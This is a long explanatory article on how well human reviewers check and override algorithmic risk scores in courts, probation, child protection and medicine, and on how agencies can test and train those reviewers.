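In the 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported that after the tool arrived, defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. Judges were therefore using the scores, although they appeared to use them less over time. The researchers found no robust evidence that these sentencing changes reduced reoffending. In the published version (2024), they likewise found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

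Virginia's tool recommended some defendants for diversion, meaning a sentence other than prison or jail. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article that cites the study, judges overrode 57 percent of the recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of those against it. A tool can do little to reduce incarceration if judges reject more than half of its recommendations for diversion.

The judges' departures from the score also affected disparities by age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a person's risk score, but judges consistently gave young defendants more lenient sentences. This leniency is at least part of the reason reoffending did not fall. Using simulations, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

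Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame, so a judge can fully believe a 19-year-old's high risk score and still give a lighter sentence. If the only aim were to prevent reoffending, that leniency would look like a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues note that their method is hard to apply to sentencing for this reason. The misconduct rate is a fair measure of a judge only when preventing misconduct is the judge's only lawful aim.

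### Less accurate than the score, but still informative

A reviewer who is less accurate than a score overall may still know something that the score leaves out, so even where prediction is the only aim, these results don't show that an agency's reviewers have nothing to add. A doctor might send home too many patients with dangerous scores, for example, but be good at noticing which of two patients with the same score is about to faint.

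*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), by Rohan Alur and colleagues, presents a statistical test of whether a person's predictions draw on information the algorithm doesn't have. The test needs a record of the algorithm's inputs, the person's predictions and the outcomes. It pairs cases with the same or nearly the same inputs, so that the algorithm has little or no basis for telling them apart. A computer then swaps the person's two predictions in a random selection of pairs and recounts the errors, repeating this many times. If the person knows nothing beyond the inputs, the swapped predictions should be about as accurate as the real ones. If the real predictions have fewer errors than almost all of the swapped versions, the person must be using other information.

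In an invented example, a hospital finds 40 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the risk score. In each pair, one patient needed urgent care and the other didn't, and the doctor admitted one and sent the other home. A doctor with no extra information should admit the right patient in about 20 pairs. If the doctor was right in 30, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is about one in 900.

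The researchers applied the test to emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. To help decide whether to admit these patients, doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard tool based on nine patient characteristics. According to international guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

In his summary of the study, Alur reports that admitting patients by the score alone would have been modestly better than the doctors' decisions. It would have caught a similar share of the patients who needed care and sent home many more of those who didn't. Yet the doctors could reliably tell apart patients with identical scores, so they had useful information that the score lacked.

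Despite this result, an algorithm could still replace the doctors. Two patients can reach the same score through different symptoms, and a better formula might distinguish them using the same nine characteristics. Alur also warns that the test ignores the effect of a decision on its outcome, which could matter if admission changes how a patient's illness develops. However, a doctor's decision to admit someone doesn't by itself settle whether the patient needed treatment. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a paper on the same problem, explains that a specialist usually makes the later decision about urgent treatment to stop the bleeding.

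The bail study contains similar evidence about judges. Angelova and colleagues modeled the release decisions of more skilled and less skilled judges separately, using only the facts available to both the judges and the algorithm. The two models performed almost equally well. But the more skilled judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they benefited from facts the model lacked. The less skilled judges did worse than their model, so whatever else they considered probably made their decisions less accurate.

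A reviewer also has to give extra information the right weight. In federal probation, officers who made discretionary overrides may have noticed a small difference in risk and given it too much weight, moving people up by a whole category or more. A score might sometimes help reviewers weigh extra information. In the child-protection trial reported in *Better Together?*, notes from team discussions suggest that seeing the score led workers to pay more attention to information that complemented it. The paper's simulations also suggest that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone on both efficiency and equity.

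### When a score changes what people care about

These studies measure how well people predict, but a score can also affect how much weight people give to risk. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court and would normally release someone at that level, because the defendant could lose a job while in jail. Seeing a risk score may make the danger seem more important, and the judge may detain the defendant even though the estimate is still 30 percent.

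A study that only compares decisions made with and without a score can't show whether the score changed people's estimates of risk or their priorities. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated the two in an online experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Participants made decisions about either pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. The researchers estimated how likely participants were to detain a defendant or refuse a loan at each level of perceived risk, and whether seeing a score changed that likelihood.

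The scores made people's predictions more accurate but also changed how they used those predictions. In the bail setting, participants became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan setting, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced aid by 8.3 percent. Green and Chen conclude that these shifts counteracted the potential benefits of better predictions.

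The participants were not officials, so these effects may differ in size for real judges. But professionals do seem to respond to more than the risk score. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. The study could not show whether the judges had changed their estimates of risk or how much weight they gave to risk.

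A recommendation can also affect real decisions independently of the score behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks the recommendation may have changed the consequences judges expected from their decisions. For example, a judge might expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm also recommended release. If so, a low override rate may partly reflect the protection from blame that judges get by following recommendations.

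### When an override is an error

An agency can fairly call overrides prediction errors when the reviewer's only lawful task is to predict an outcome, the agency can measure that outcome, and the overrides make results worse at the same rate of intervention. The bail court in Angelova and colleagues' study nearly meets these conditions. Even there, the evidence concerns a pattern over many cases. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person is arrested again, the judge may still have been right that the risk was low.

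An override can also be an error regardless of the outcome. The reviewer may have misread the record or counted the same fact twice. A judge who relied on a defendant's race would be acting unlawfully even if the prediction turned out to be right.

If the law allows aims other than reducing risk, a reviewer may accept the score but override the recommended action. A Virginia judge who gives a young defendant a shorter sentence because youth reduces blame hasn't made a prediction error, even if the defendant later reoffends. But a judge who was lenient because they wrongly believed that young people rarely reoffend would have made an error that the score could have corrected.

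Federal probation officers gave some reasons that don't fit easily into either group. In about 9 percent of discretionary overrides, they cited location monitoring, which creates more work for the officer but doesn't mean that the person is more dangerous. Cohen and colleagues question whether workload should lead to an override. When officers raise a risk level to make time for monitoring, later readers of the file may mistake that for a judgment about danger. Agencies could avoid this by recording the estimated risk and the chosen level of supervision separately, and by asking reviewers which of the two they disagree with.

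## How can a reviewer's competence be measured?

Angelova and colleagues needed almost 38,000 bail cases to study how well judges override an algorithm. Few agencies have that many cases, and many never learn whether a particular decision was right. An agency can avoid both problems by giving its reviewers cases with known answers and counting their mistakes.

### Attendance, job titles, confidence and override rates

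Training records are easier to collect than test results, but they are weak evidence of what people learned. In Douglas County, every caseworker had attended a three-hour session on the risk score, but some still did not know which records it used.

Job titles and years of service are also weak measures of competence. Among the bail judges, neither experience nor a law degree predicted who would improve on the algorithm. Recent practice may matter more than seniority. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precision approach by hand than total flying experience was.

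Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to their competence. The online participants in Green and Chen's experiments could not tell how accurate their predictions were. Reviewers who rarely learn how cases end have little chance to correct a mistaken opinion of their own skill.

Override rates alone don't show whether a reviewer is competent, though the software records them automatically. A reviewer may rarely override scores because the scores are good or because the reviewer approves everything. Cohen and colleagues needed arrest records as well as override data to find that federal probation officers' overrides made predictions worse.

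### Separating skill from readiness to object

A useful measure has to distinguish reviewers who object to the right cases from those who simply object often. D-prime does this by comparing two rates:

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

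In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the discerning reviewer upheld 80 percent of the true flags (the hit rate) and 40 percent of the false ones (the false-alarm rate). The difference between the z-scores of these rates is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. The result is the same if a "hit" means rejecting a false flag. The reviewer rejected 60 percent of the false flags and 20 percent of the true ones, which gives 0.25 − (−0.84), also about 1.1.

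The table adds two more reviewers to the three in that example.

| Reviewer | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Override rate | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 40% | 50% | 1.1 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Wrong instincts | 40% | 53% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Discerning, but slow to object | 95% | 71% | 23% | 1.1 |
| Discerning, but quick to object | 50% | 14% | 77% | 1.1 |

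The three discerning reviewers are equally skilled, but their override rates range from 23 to 77 percent. An agency that judged its staff by override rate would treat the coin-tosser as equal to the discerning reviewer with the same rate, and might discipline one of the other two discerning reviewers.

A d-prime of 1.1 is fairly modest. Given one true flag and one false flag, this reviewer would pick out the true one about 78 percent of the time, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.78. This assumes that the reviewer's levels of suspicion for true and false flags follow bell curves of equal width. Gan and Gan recommend a different index if test results do not fit that assumption.

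D-prime does not show whether a reviewer objects too readily or not readily enough. The reviewer who is quick to object drops half of the harmful cases that the score flagged, which a child-protection agency might find unacceptable. The agency should therefore report both rates along with d-prime.

It can also calculate a pass mark from the two rates it wants. If reviewers should catch 80 percent of wrong scores and object to no more than 20 percent of correct ones, they need a d-prime of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7, which the discerning reviewer would not reach. Catching 90 percent of wrong scores while objecting to only 5 percent of correct ones would require about 2.9.

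### A test with planted errors

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer, placed among a reviewer's cases. Gan and Gan suggest planting errors when natural errors are too rare to test people on, as software testers plant faults in programs. Their proposal concerns human checkers in general, but an agency could adapt it for risk scores.

To test its screeners, a child-abuse hotline would first choose which errors they should catch. It might remove earlier referrals from the data behind a score, as the software fault in Allegheny County did, or link a stranger's record to the mother. It might also pair a low score with a call about a serious new injury, which the model does not take into account. Screeners who are good at catching one kind of error may be poor at catching another, so the hotline should report the results for each kind separately.

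A prediction that merely turned out wrong makes a poor test case, because the file may contain no error to find.

People who did not build the score and do not supervise the screeners should then decide the right answers. For a missing referral, they only need to check the records. For the seriousness of an injury, several experts should read the file separately, without seeing the score. The hotline should keep only the cases on which they agree.

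The test also needs cases with correct scores, because a screener who rejected every score would catch every planted error. The correct cases should look as difficult as the ones with planted errors. If only the cases with errors involve families with long histories, screeners can pass by rejecting the score whenever a family has a long history.

Screeners will probably take more care if they know which cases are tests. The hotline can tell them that it runs tests, but not when. If it plants test cases in the live system, it must intercept them before anyone acts on them, so that no investigator visits a family because of an invented call.

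Finally, the hotline should test screeners with and without the score. It can give half of them a file with a score and the other half the same file without one, then swap the groups for the next file. Suppose screeners make the right decision in 80 percent of the files when they see no score, but in only 55 percent when they see a wrong one. Many of their errors would then come from relying on the wrong score. If they were right only 55 percent of the time without a score too, their main difficulty would be reading the files, and warnings about automation bias would do little good.

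Gan and Gan add a test of the software on its own. In their model, if a person and an automated tool have independent information and the person uses all of it, the squares of their d-primes add up:

(d-prime together)² = (d-prime of the person alone)² + (d-prime of the tool alone)²

A person with a d-prime of 1.6 and a tool with a d-prime of 2.5 should reach about 3.0 together. A lower result means that their information overlaps or that the person is using the tool poorly, for example by deferring to it. If the tool shows only a flag instead of a graded score, part of the shortfall may come from the detail the flag leaves out.

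### How many test cases are enough

Small tests give very uncertain results. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 percent. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 percent.

The role of chance in a short test matters most when a reviewer's job depends on the result. If passing requires catching 16 of 20 errors, a reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors in the long run would still pass nearly a quarter of the time, and one who catches 80 percent would fail more than a third of the time.

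D-prime is even less certain, because it also depends on the sample of correct cases. For the discerning reviewer, a test with 20 wrong scores and 20 correct ones would give a margin of error from about 0.3, which is barely better than chance, to 1.9, which is above the pass mark of 1.7. With 100 of each, the margin would run from about 0.7 to 1.5. Extra correct cases help most when the reviewer rarely objects to them. In Gan and Gan's example, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, and using 400 correct cases instead of 100 cuts the standard error of d-prime from 0.25 to 0.16.

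A test of 200 cases would take one person a full working week at the Douglas County team's average pace of 12 minutes per referral. An agency could spread the work out by planting two errors a week for each reviewer, or about 100 a year.

An agency could also pool results across reviewers. If 25 reviewers each see eight planted errors, the agency has 200 results and can estimate fairly well what share of errors the office catches, though it learns little about any one person. The margin of error should allow for differences between reviewers, since 200 answers from 25 people carry less information than 200 answers from 200 people.

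### What existing certification tests measure

Agencies already run tests with known answers, but mostly for raters. Federal probation officers must attend a 16-hour course in person and pass an online exam before they use the PCRA, according to *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2018). The course includes practice in scoring test cases. In the exam, officers watch videos of hypothetical interviews, read supporting documents such as presentence reports and prison records, and fill in the scoring sheets. Those who fail have to take an online course until they pass.

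The overview gives no pass mark. Officers had to recertify every year under both the 2011 and the 2018 rules, although the courts have also said the interval is two years. The Administrative Office's 2011 edition of the overview says that using the PCRA without current certification is "strictly prohibited".

Lowenkamp and colleagues explain that the courts created ten vignettes, covering all four risk categories, to make sure officers could score accurately before they assessed a real person. But the published results cover only whether officers agreed with each other, not whether their scores were accurate.

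Officers also don't have to judge a finished score in the exam. The officers whose overrides made predictions worse between 2012 and 2017 worked under these certification rules.

West Virginia set a numerical standard for raters using a different tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a questionnaire about the risks and needs of people convicted of crimes. The Justice Center for Evidence Based Practice's *Statewide LS/CMI User and User Trainer Certification Policy* (2011, revised 2012) required raters to score at least 75 percent on a content exam and a rating exam after a workshop of three or four days. In the main section of the rating exam, they could get no more than six items wrong, and their total had to be within three points of the correct one.

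The limit on wrong items is useful because errors can cancel out in the total. A rater who scores three items too high and three too low can reach the right total while misunderstanding the person's problems. Even within the limit on the total, an error of three points could put someone on the wrong side of a cut-off.

Raters who failed could retake the exams once, and after a second failure they had to repeat the workshop. Certification lasted two years. To renew it, they had to complete at least five assessments a year, which a supervisor or trainer checked, and pass both exams again.

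The policy also covered case managers, whose job was closer to a reviewer's because they used LS/CMI results but did not score the questionnaire. Their test was easier. After a workshop of one or two days, they needed 75 percent on a single exam to be certified for three years. The policy did not require the exam to include an assessment with a mistake in it.

### Raters who agree and are still wrong

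Researchers have often tested raters by comparing them with one another. For example, *Assessing the Inter-Rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised (LSI-R)* (2004) reported how closely 167 trainees agreed when they scored vignettes with an older tool from the same family as the LS/CMI.

Labrecque, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy*, also compared raters' scores with a correct answer. Four trained university students listened to recordings of nine interviews and completed the LS/CMI questionnaire for each. Expert trainers had set a "gold standard" score for every interview. According to Portland State University's summary, agreement among the students was adequate to strong in most sections, but their accuracy varied widely.

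Raters were less consistent and less accurate on companions and attitudes toward crime than on education, employment and family. A rater can establish in an interview whether someone has a job, but has to infer an attitude from what the person chooses to say.

With four students and nine interviews, the study is too small to show how often working officers make these mistakes, but it does show why an agency that measures only agreement may certify people too early. Agreement could also overstate reviewers' competence. If everyone in an office wrongly believes that a parent's criminal record raises the score, they will agree with one another about which scores look too low.

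### Testing people without the software

Reviewers who perform well with a tool may be unable to manage when it fails, because skills fade without practice. Gan and Gan modeled an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organization pays for training, practice without the checker, and the harm from uncaught errors, and it chooses the combination with the lowest expected cost.

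In the model, a better checker can lead the organization to keep less human skill, because each extra unit of skill prevents fewer errors while the checker works. The table shows the share of errors detected in a simulation with three checkers, when people wrongly object to 5 percent of sound cases.

| Checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
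| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization stops routine practice altogether. When that checker fails, the organization's staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, not much more than the 13 percent that people with no task-specific training would catch. The organization starts retraining at once, so the staff recover most of the difference over the next ten periods.

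These results come from a model, and nobody has measured them in a real office. They depend on the assumption that people and the checker supply the same kind of evidence. If a tool instead makes expert judgment more valuable, the organization may keep more skill. The organization in the model has lower expected costs with the best checker, even after counting the harm from missed errors, so it isn't being careless.

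The closest real evidence comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so changes in patients or in doctors' effort could explain part of the drop.

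A hotline could lose skill in a similar way if its screeners stopped reading family histories because a score seemed to summarize them. In Allegheny County, new staff compensated for low scores about as well as veterans did, so the loss isn't inevitable. But an agency won't notice the loss if it tests its reviewers only with a working score.

If staff are retrained only after a failure, their capability can stay below the minimum until the training takes effect. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10 percent of their capability each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the minimum until then, they need to start 37 percent above it.

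### Reactors, cockpits and airport checkpoints

Nuclear power has much stricter rules. To keep an active license in the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter, according to Gan and Gan. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return. Licensed operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

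Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, but that rule doesn't ensure that they practice flying by hand. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually, although it had been encouraging airlines since 2013 to give them that practice.

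Gan and Gan suggest applying the main parts of the reactor rules to people who check automated work. Reviewers would handle a minimum number of cases without the tool, take regular tests without it, and work under supervision if they fell below the standard. The minimum would depend on how much practice people need to keep detecting errors. An agency could learn this by retesting the same reviewers over time, but it would need many test cases to detect a gradual decline.

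Tests can be hidden in a reviewer's ordinary work, as they are in airport security. Threat image projection software adds a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener flags the bag, and then reveals that the threat was artificial. This lets an airport collect results over many shifts without taking screeners away from their work.

A benefit office could plant wrong fraud scores among real claims in much the same way, and the "mystery shopping" exercises that the ICO suggests are a version of this. But choosing the test cases would be harder, because reasonable investigators may disagree about whether a claim deserves a closer look, whereas everyone agrees that a bag with a gun in it should be stopped.

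### Are the test cases too artificial?

People may behave differently in a test than at work. Forensic psychologists have this concern about the PCL-R, a checklist for assessing psychopathy. Its manual reports a reliability of 0.89 for the total score, but according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*, this figure comes from research in which raters received standardized training and worked independently. Researchers often checked the ratings, and retrained or replaced unreliable raters. Psychologists in ordinary practice don't work under those conditions.

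An agency can reduce the problem by altering one fact in a real closed file instead of inventing a whole case, and by hiding the test among live work. It should also keep planted errors fairly rare. If half of the test cases contain an error and only one real case in 50 does, reviewers may search much harder during the test than usual.

A test with planted errors can reveal a serious weakness. Reviewers who miss most of the errors when they have plenty of time and know they are being tested are unlikely to do better when they are busy. A good result is harder to interpret, because reviewers may have tried harder than usual and the test covers only the errors that someone thought to plant. If an agency later discovers a real fault, it can check whether the reviewers who caught the planted errors also made good decisions on the affected cases.

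### What if experts disagree about the answer?

Tests of whether reviewers notice missing, outdated or misattributed records can have firm answers, even in fields where people disagree about much else. For example, whether a parent had five earlier referrals is a matter of fact.

Judgments about danger are harder to test. If the agency keeps only the cases on which independent experts agree, the test will be easier than the job, and the experts may also share a mistake. The LS/CMI results suggest that this limitation is real, since the students had the most trouble with the subjective parts of the questionnaire. An agency should report how many cases it dropped because the experts disagreed. If that number is large, "correct" review is poorly defined for those cases, and the agency shouldn't fail a reviewer for choosing one of the answers the experts gave.

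Some disagreements are about values, such as how much risk justifies detaining a defendant. Testers can ask reviewers separately for the estimated risk, the facts behind it and the decision, and mark only the answers that have an agreed standard. Such a test can't show that a reviewer weighs liberty against safety correctly.

### Tests and blame

Staff may fear that managers will use test results to blame them for a bad system. Green objects to human review in general for the same reason. Small tests make this problem worse, because if a manager ranks reviewers on 20 cases each, the ranking will mostly reflect luck.

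Some programs use test results in better ways. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts collects data from the PCRA exam to improve the course and the tool. In West Virginia, raters who didn't meet the requirements had to work under supervision until they did, and reactor operators who lack recent practice return to work under a similar arrangement. These written rules don't show how individual supervisors treat people who do badly.

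An agency is less likely to blame reviewers unfairly if it first looks at the errors that most of them miss. If nearly all of them overlook a missing referral, the screen probably hides the records or the schedule leaves no time to open them. An experienced reviewer who repeatedly misses errors that colleagues catch, over enough cases to rule out bad luck, probably needs help or a different job.

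## What training do reviewers need, and does it work?

An agency that knows which errors its reviewers miss can build its training around those errors. Most legal requirements for training are less specific. Much of the research on training concerns raters, and it shows that people can quickly learn to apply scoring rules consistently. There is much less evidence that training helps reviewers notice a wrong score.

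### What to teach reviewers

Reviewers need to know what the score predicts, or they may use it to answer a different question. The PCRA's developers wrote in Federal Probation's *Evidence-based Practices in Action* (2011) that the original tool estimated how likely someone was to be arrested again, not how serious the offense would be. An officer who takes a low score to mean that a person isn't dangerous is misreading it. Reviewers also need to know what the score leaves out. Some Douglas County caseworkers still didn't know this after their training session, so a trainer has to check that reviewers have learned it. The trainer could, for example, list ten facts about a family and ask which could have changed the score.

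A lesson on probability should stop reviewers from treating a high score as a near certainty. Stating percentages as counts of people can help. Of every 100 men whom PATTERN flagged for violence, about 32 had a new arrest for violence within three years and 68 did not. A reviewer should be able to give both numbers, and the period they cover, before using the flag.

Reviewers check inputs by comparing the data behind a score with the original records. They should look for missing history, records that belong to someone else, and outdated scores. The PCRA's developers found that a score's age matters a great deal. Among people first rated as moderate risk, 38 percent of those still rated moderate at their last assessment had a new arrest, compared with 18 percent of those who had dropped to low/moderate and 61 percent of those who had risen to high. A reviewer who relied on the first score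 would treat all three groups alike.

An override is easiest to justify when the reviewer knows a well-supported fact that is relevant to the decision and missing from the score. Training should teach reviewers not to count a fact twice or give a new fact too much weight, as federal probation officers often did. A trainer could show reviewers the outcomes of closed cases with the same score. If 18 of 100 people with the new fact were later arrested, compared with 15 of 100 without it, the fact doesn't justify a large change in supervision.

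Reviewers should also learn to record why they accept a score. If they give reasons only for overrides, nobody can tell later whether they examined the scores they followed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites an opinion article by Sokol that similarly advises clinicians to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation by something other than the fact that the system produced it, and to write that justification down. For a risk score, a useful note would name the deciding fact and its source.

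A lesson on automation bias has to cover missing alerts as well as false ones. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but a hotline screener could similarly overlook a serious call that has no flag.

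Reviewers may also defer too readily to people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers said it came from an AI system or a human expert. The lesson should therefore teach reviewers to check advice from any source.

### Evidence on raters

Federal probation officers became much more consistent after they learned to use the PCRA. In *Training to See Risk*, Oleson, VanBenschoten and colleagues tested officers at four regional training meetings in 2010 and 2011. The officers watched a 24-minute mock interview with a man in his fifties who had a long history of methamphetamine addiction and firearms charges. He now had a job and a stable home, and was staying off drugs. They also read his presentence report and prison release papers. Each officer worked alone and placed him in one of four risk categories.

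On the second day, after learning the scoring rules and practicing on several cases, the officers watched the same video and scored the man with the PCRA. His correct score was 6, which is low/moderate risk. The first time, 2 percent of 1,087 officers had called him low risk, 30 percent low/moderate, just over 50 percent moderate and 17 percent high. With the PCRA, 91 percent of 1,049 officers chose low/moderate, and none chose high. A consensus measure, which equals 1 if everyone picks the same category and 0 if half pick the lowest and half the highest, rose from 0.66 to 0.93.

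Training may not account for all of this improvement. The officers had the tool the second time and had already seen the interview. The first time, nobody had defined the four categories, so two officers who saw the same level of risk could have chosen different labels. An answer counted as correct if it matched the PCRA's, so the exercise can't show that officers became better at predicting arrests.

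The courts had asked every officer to complete an eight-hour online course on the principles of risk assessment before the meeting. If most officers did so, the first round of ratings shows that the general course was no substitute for learning the scoring rules.

About two-thirds of the officers initially put the man in too high a category. Oleson and colleagues point out that officers face serious consequences for missing a dangerous person and few for overestimating someone's risk. Training on the PCRA corrected the ratings in the exercise, but it didn't change those incentives. When officers later overrode the tool in real cases, about 99 percent of their changes raised the person's risk level.

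Training also appears to work for the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY), a guide for coding a list of risk factors and then judging overall risk. In *Field reliability of the SAVRY with juvenile probation officers* (Vincent, Guy and colleagues, 2012), 408 juvenile probation officers and social workers rated four vignettes during their training. The probation officers agreed closely with an expert consensus on total scores and overall risk. Those taught by a peer serving as a master trainer did better than those taught by an expert. Peers may explain the tool through cases that officers recognize, although the two groups could have differed in other ways.

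Vincent and colleagues then looked at 80 real cases that both a probation officer and a trained research assistant had rated. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlations, was excellent for the total score and most sections, and good for overall risk. This is stronger evidence than the vignette results because it comes from daily work. But the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from training.

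Even trained raters can disagree when information is missing. The 167 trainees in *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised* had just completed three days of training on the LSI-R, a 54-item questionnaire. They all scored the same written vignette, and 86 percent placed the person in the same risk category. They agreed almost perfectly about the person's work history, but not about whether the person had ever been punished for misconduct in custody. Fifty-five percent answered no, 15 percent answered yes, and 27 percent recorded that they had too little information.

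Better training may also make scores more predictive. In *Predicting Outcome With the Level of Service Inventory-Revisited*, Flores, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2006) studied 2,030 people at nine residential facilities, some of which had formally trained their staff in the LSI-R. The researchers measured the correlation between the scores and later incarceration, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The National Institute of Corrections' *Topics in Community Corrections* (2004) gives the results from an earlier version of the study.

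| Facilities | Correlation with later incarceration | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Formal training | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| No formal training | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Three or more years' use of the LSI-R | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Less than three years' use | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |

Scores from facilities without formal training predicted almost nothing, but the study doesn't prove that training made the difference. It compared existing facilities, and those that pay for formal training may also keep better records or supervise their raters more closely. *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity*, which examined the same family of tools, found that they predicted better in studies with longer follow-up and in studies by researchers with an allegiance to them. Its authors suspect that the allegiance effect reflects more careful implementation and more agency support,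 but those researchers could also be biased.

The benefits of training may fade for individual raters. *Does staff see what experts see?* (2017) compared 78 staff members' scores on a California youth risk tool with experts' scores for the same cases. Only 59 percent of the staff scored with good accuracy. The average intraclass correlation with the experts was 0.72 for legal history but 0.52 for attitudes toward crime. Relatively new staff were closer to the experts than veterans were. This could be consistent with the better results at facilities that had used the LSI-R for longer, because an agency can improve its procedures while individual raters follow the manual less closely over time. Veterans may therefore need refresher training more than new staff do.

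### Evidence on reviewers

None of those studies asked staff to decide whether a finished score was wrong. The research closest to that task comes mainly from medicine and from experiments with decision aids. Much of it tests whether bad advice misleads people but doesn't compare ways to train them.

Warnings alone don't seem to prevent automation bias. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented it, even among experts. A warning might still reduce the bias, but it could also make people reject more correct scores.

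In a hypothetical example, reviewers see 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong. Before a warning, they reject 40 of the wrong scores and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Afterward, they reject 60 of the wrong scores and 198 of the correct ones. They catch 20 more errors but also reject 108 more correct scores. Their d-prime is about 1.0 both times, so the warning has made them more likely to reject scores but no better at telling wrong scores from correct ones.

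Researchers should measure both how often reviewers follow incorrect advice and how often they reject correct advice, because a group can do better on one without doing better on the other. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of following incorrect AI advice was 3.9 percent for the cadets and 9.0 percent for the public, but the cadets were no less reluctant to follow correct advice. Because the study compared two existing groups, the lower rate could be due to the cadets' training, their selection or other experience.

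Teaching people about AI hasn't fully protected them from its mistakes either. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

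An agency might instead show reviewers some of the score's mistakes during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reports, 27 radiologists first saw ten cases in which the supposed AI was always right, which established its credibility. It then gave wrong suggestions in 12 of the next 40 cases. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

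The experiment didn't include a group that saw errors from the start, so it can't show whether early exposure would have helped. The AI was simulated, was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and had no effect on real patients. An agency that exposes reviewers to errors early should show them at a realistic rate, since people may stop using a useful score after seeing it fail.

Research in medical education also gives some support for practice with feedback. Gan and Gan cite studies in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Risk-score reviewers could practice on closed files with known errors and learn after each file what they had missed.

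Experiments on having reviewers decide before they see the score have had mixed results, although according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), deciding first reduces over-reliance on the score. Because this rule applies to every case, it depends less on what reviewers remember from a course, but they could start entering a token judgment just to see the score.

People who form a judgment before seeing advice can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they switched from their initial answer on whether the sample was above a 25 percent threshold to the AI's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases, but in the other 38 the expert's initial answer had been right.

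Studies of the public may overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people on Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that matched their work. Training that helps online participants pay attention may therefore be less useful for caseworkers who already pay attention.

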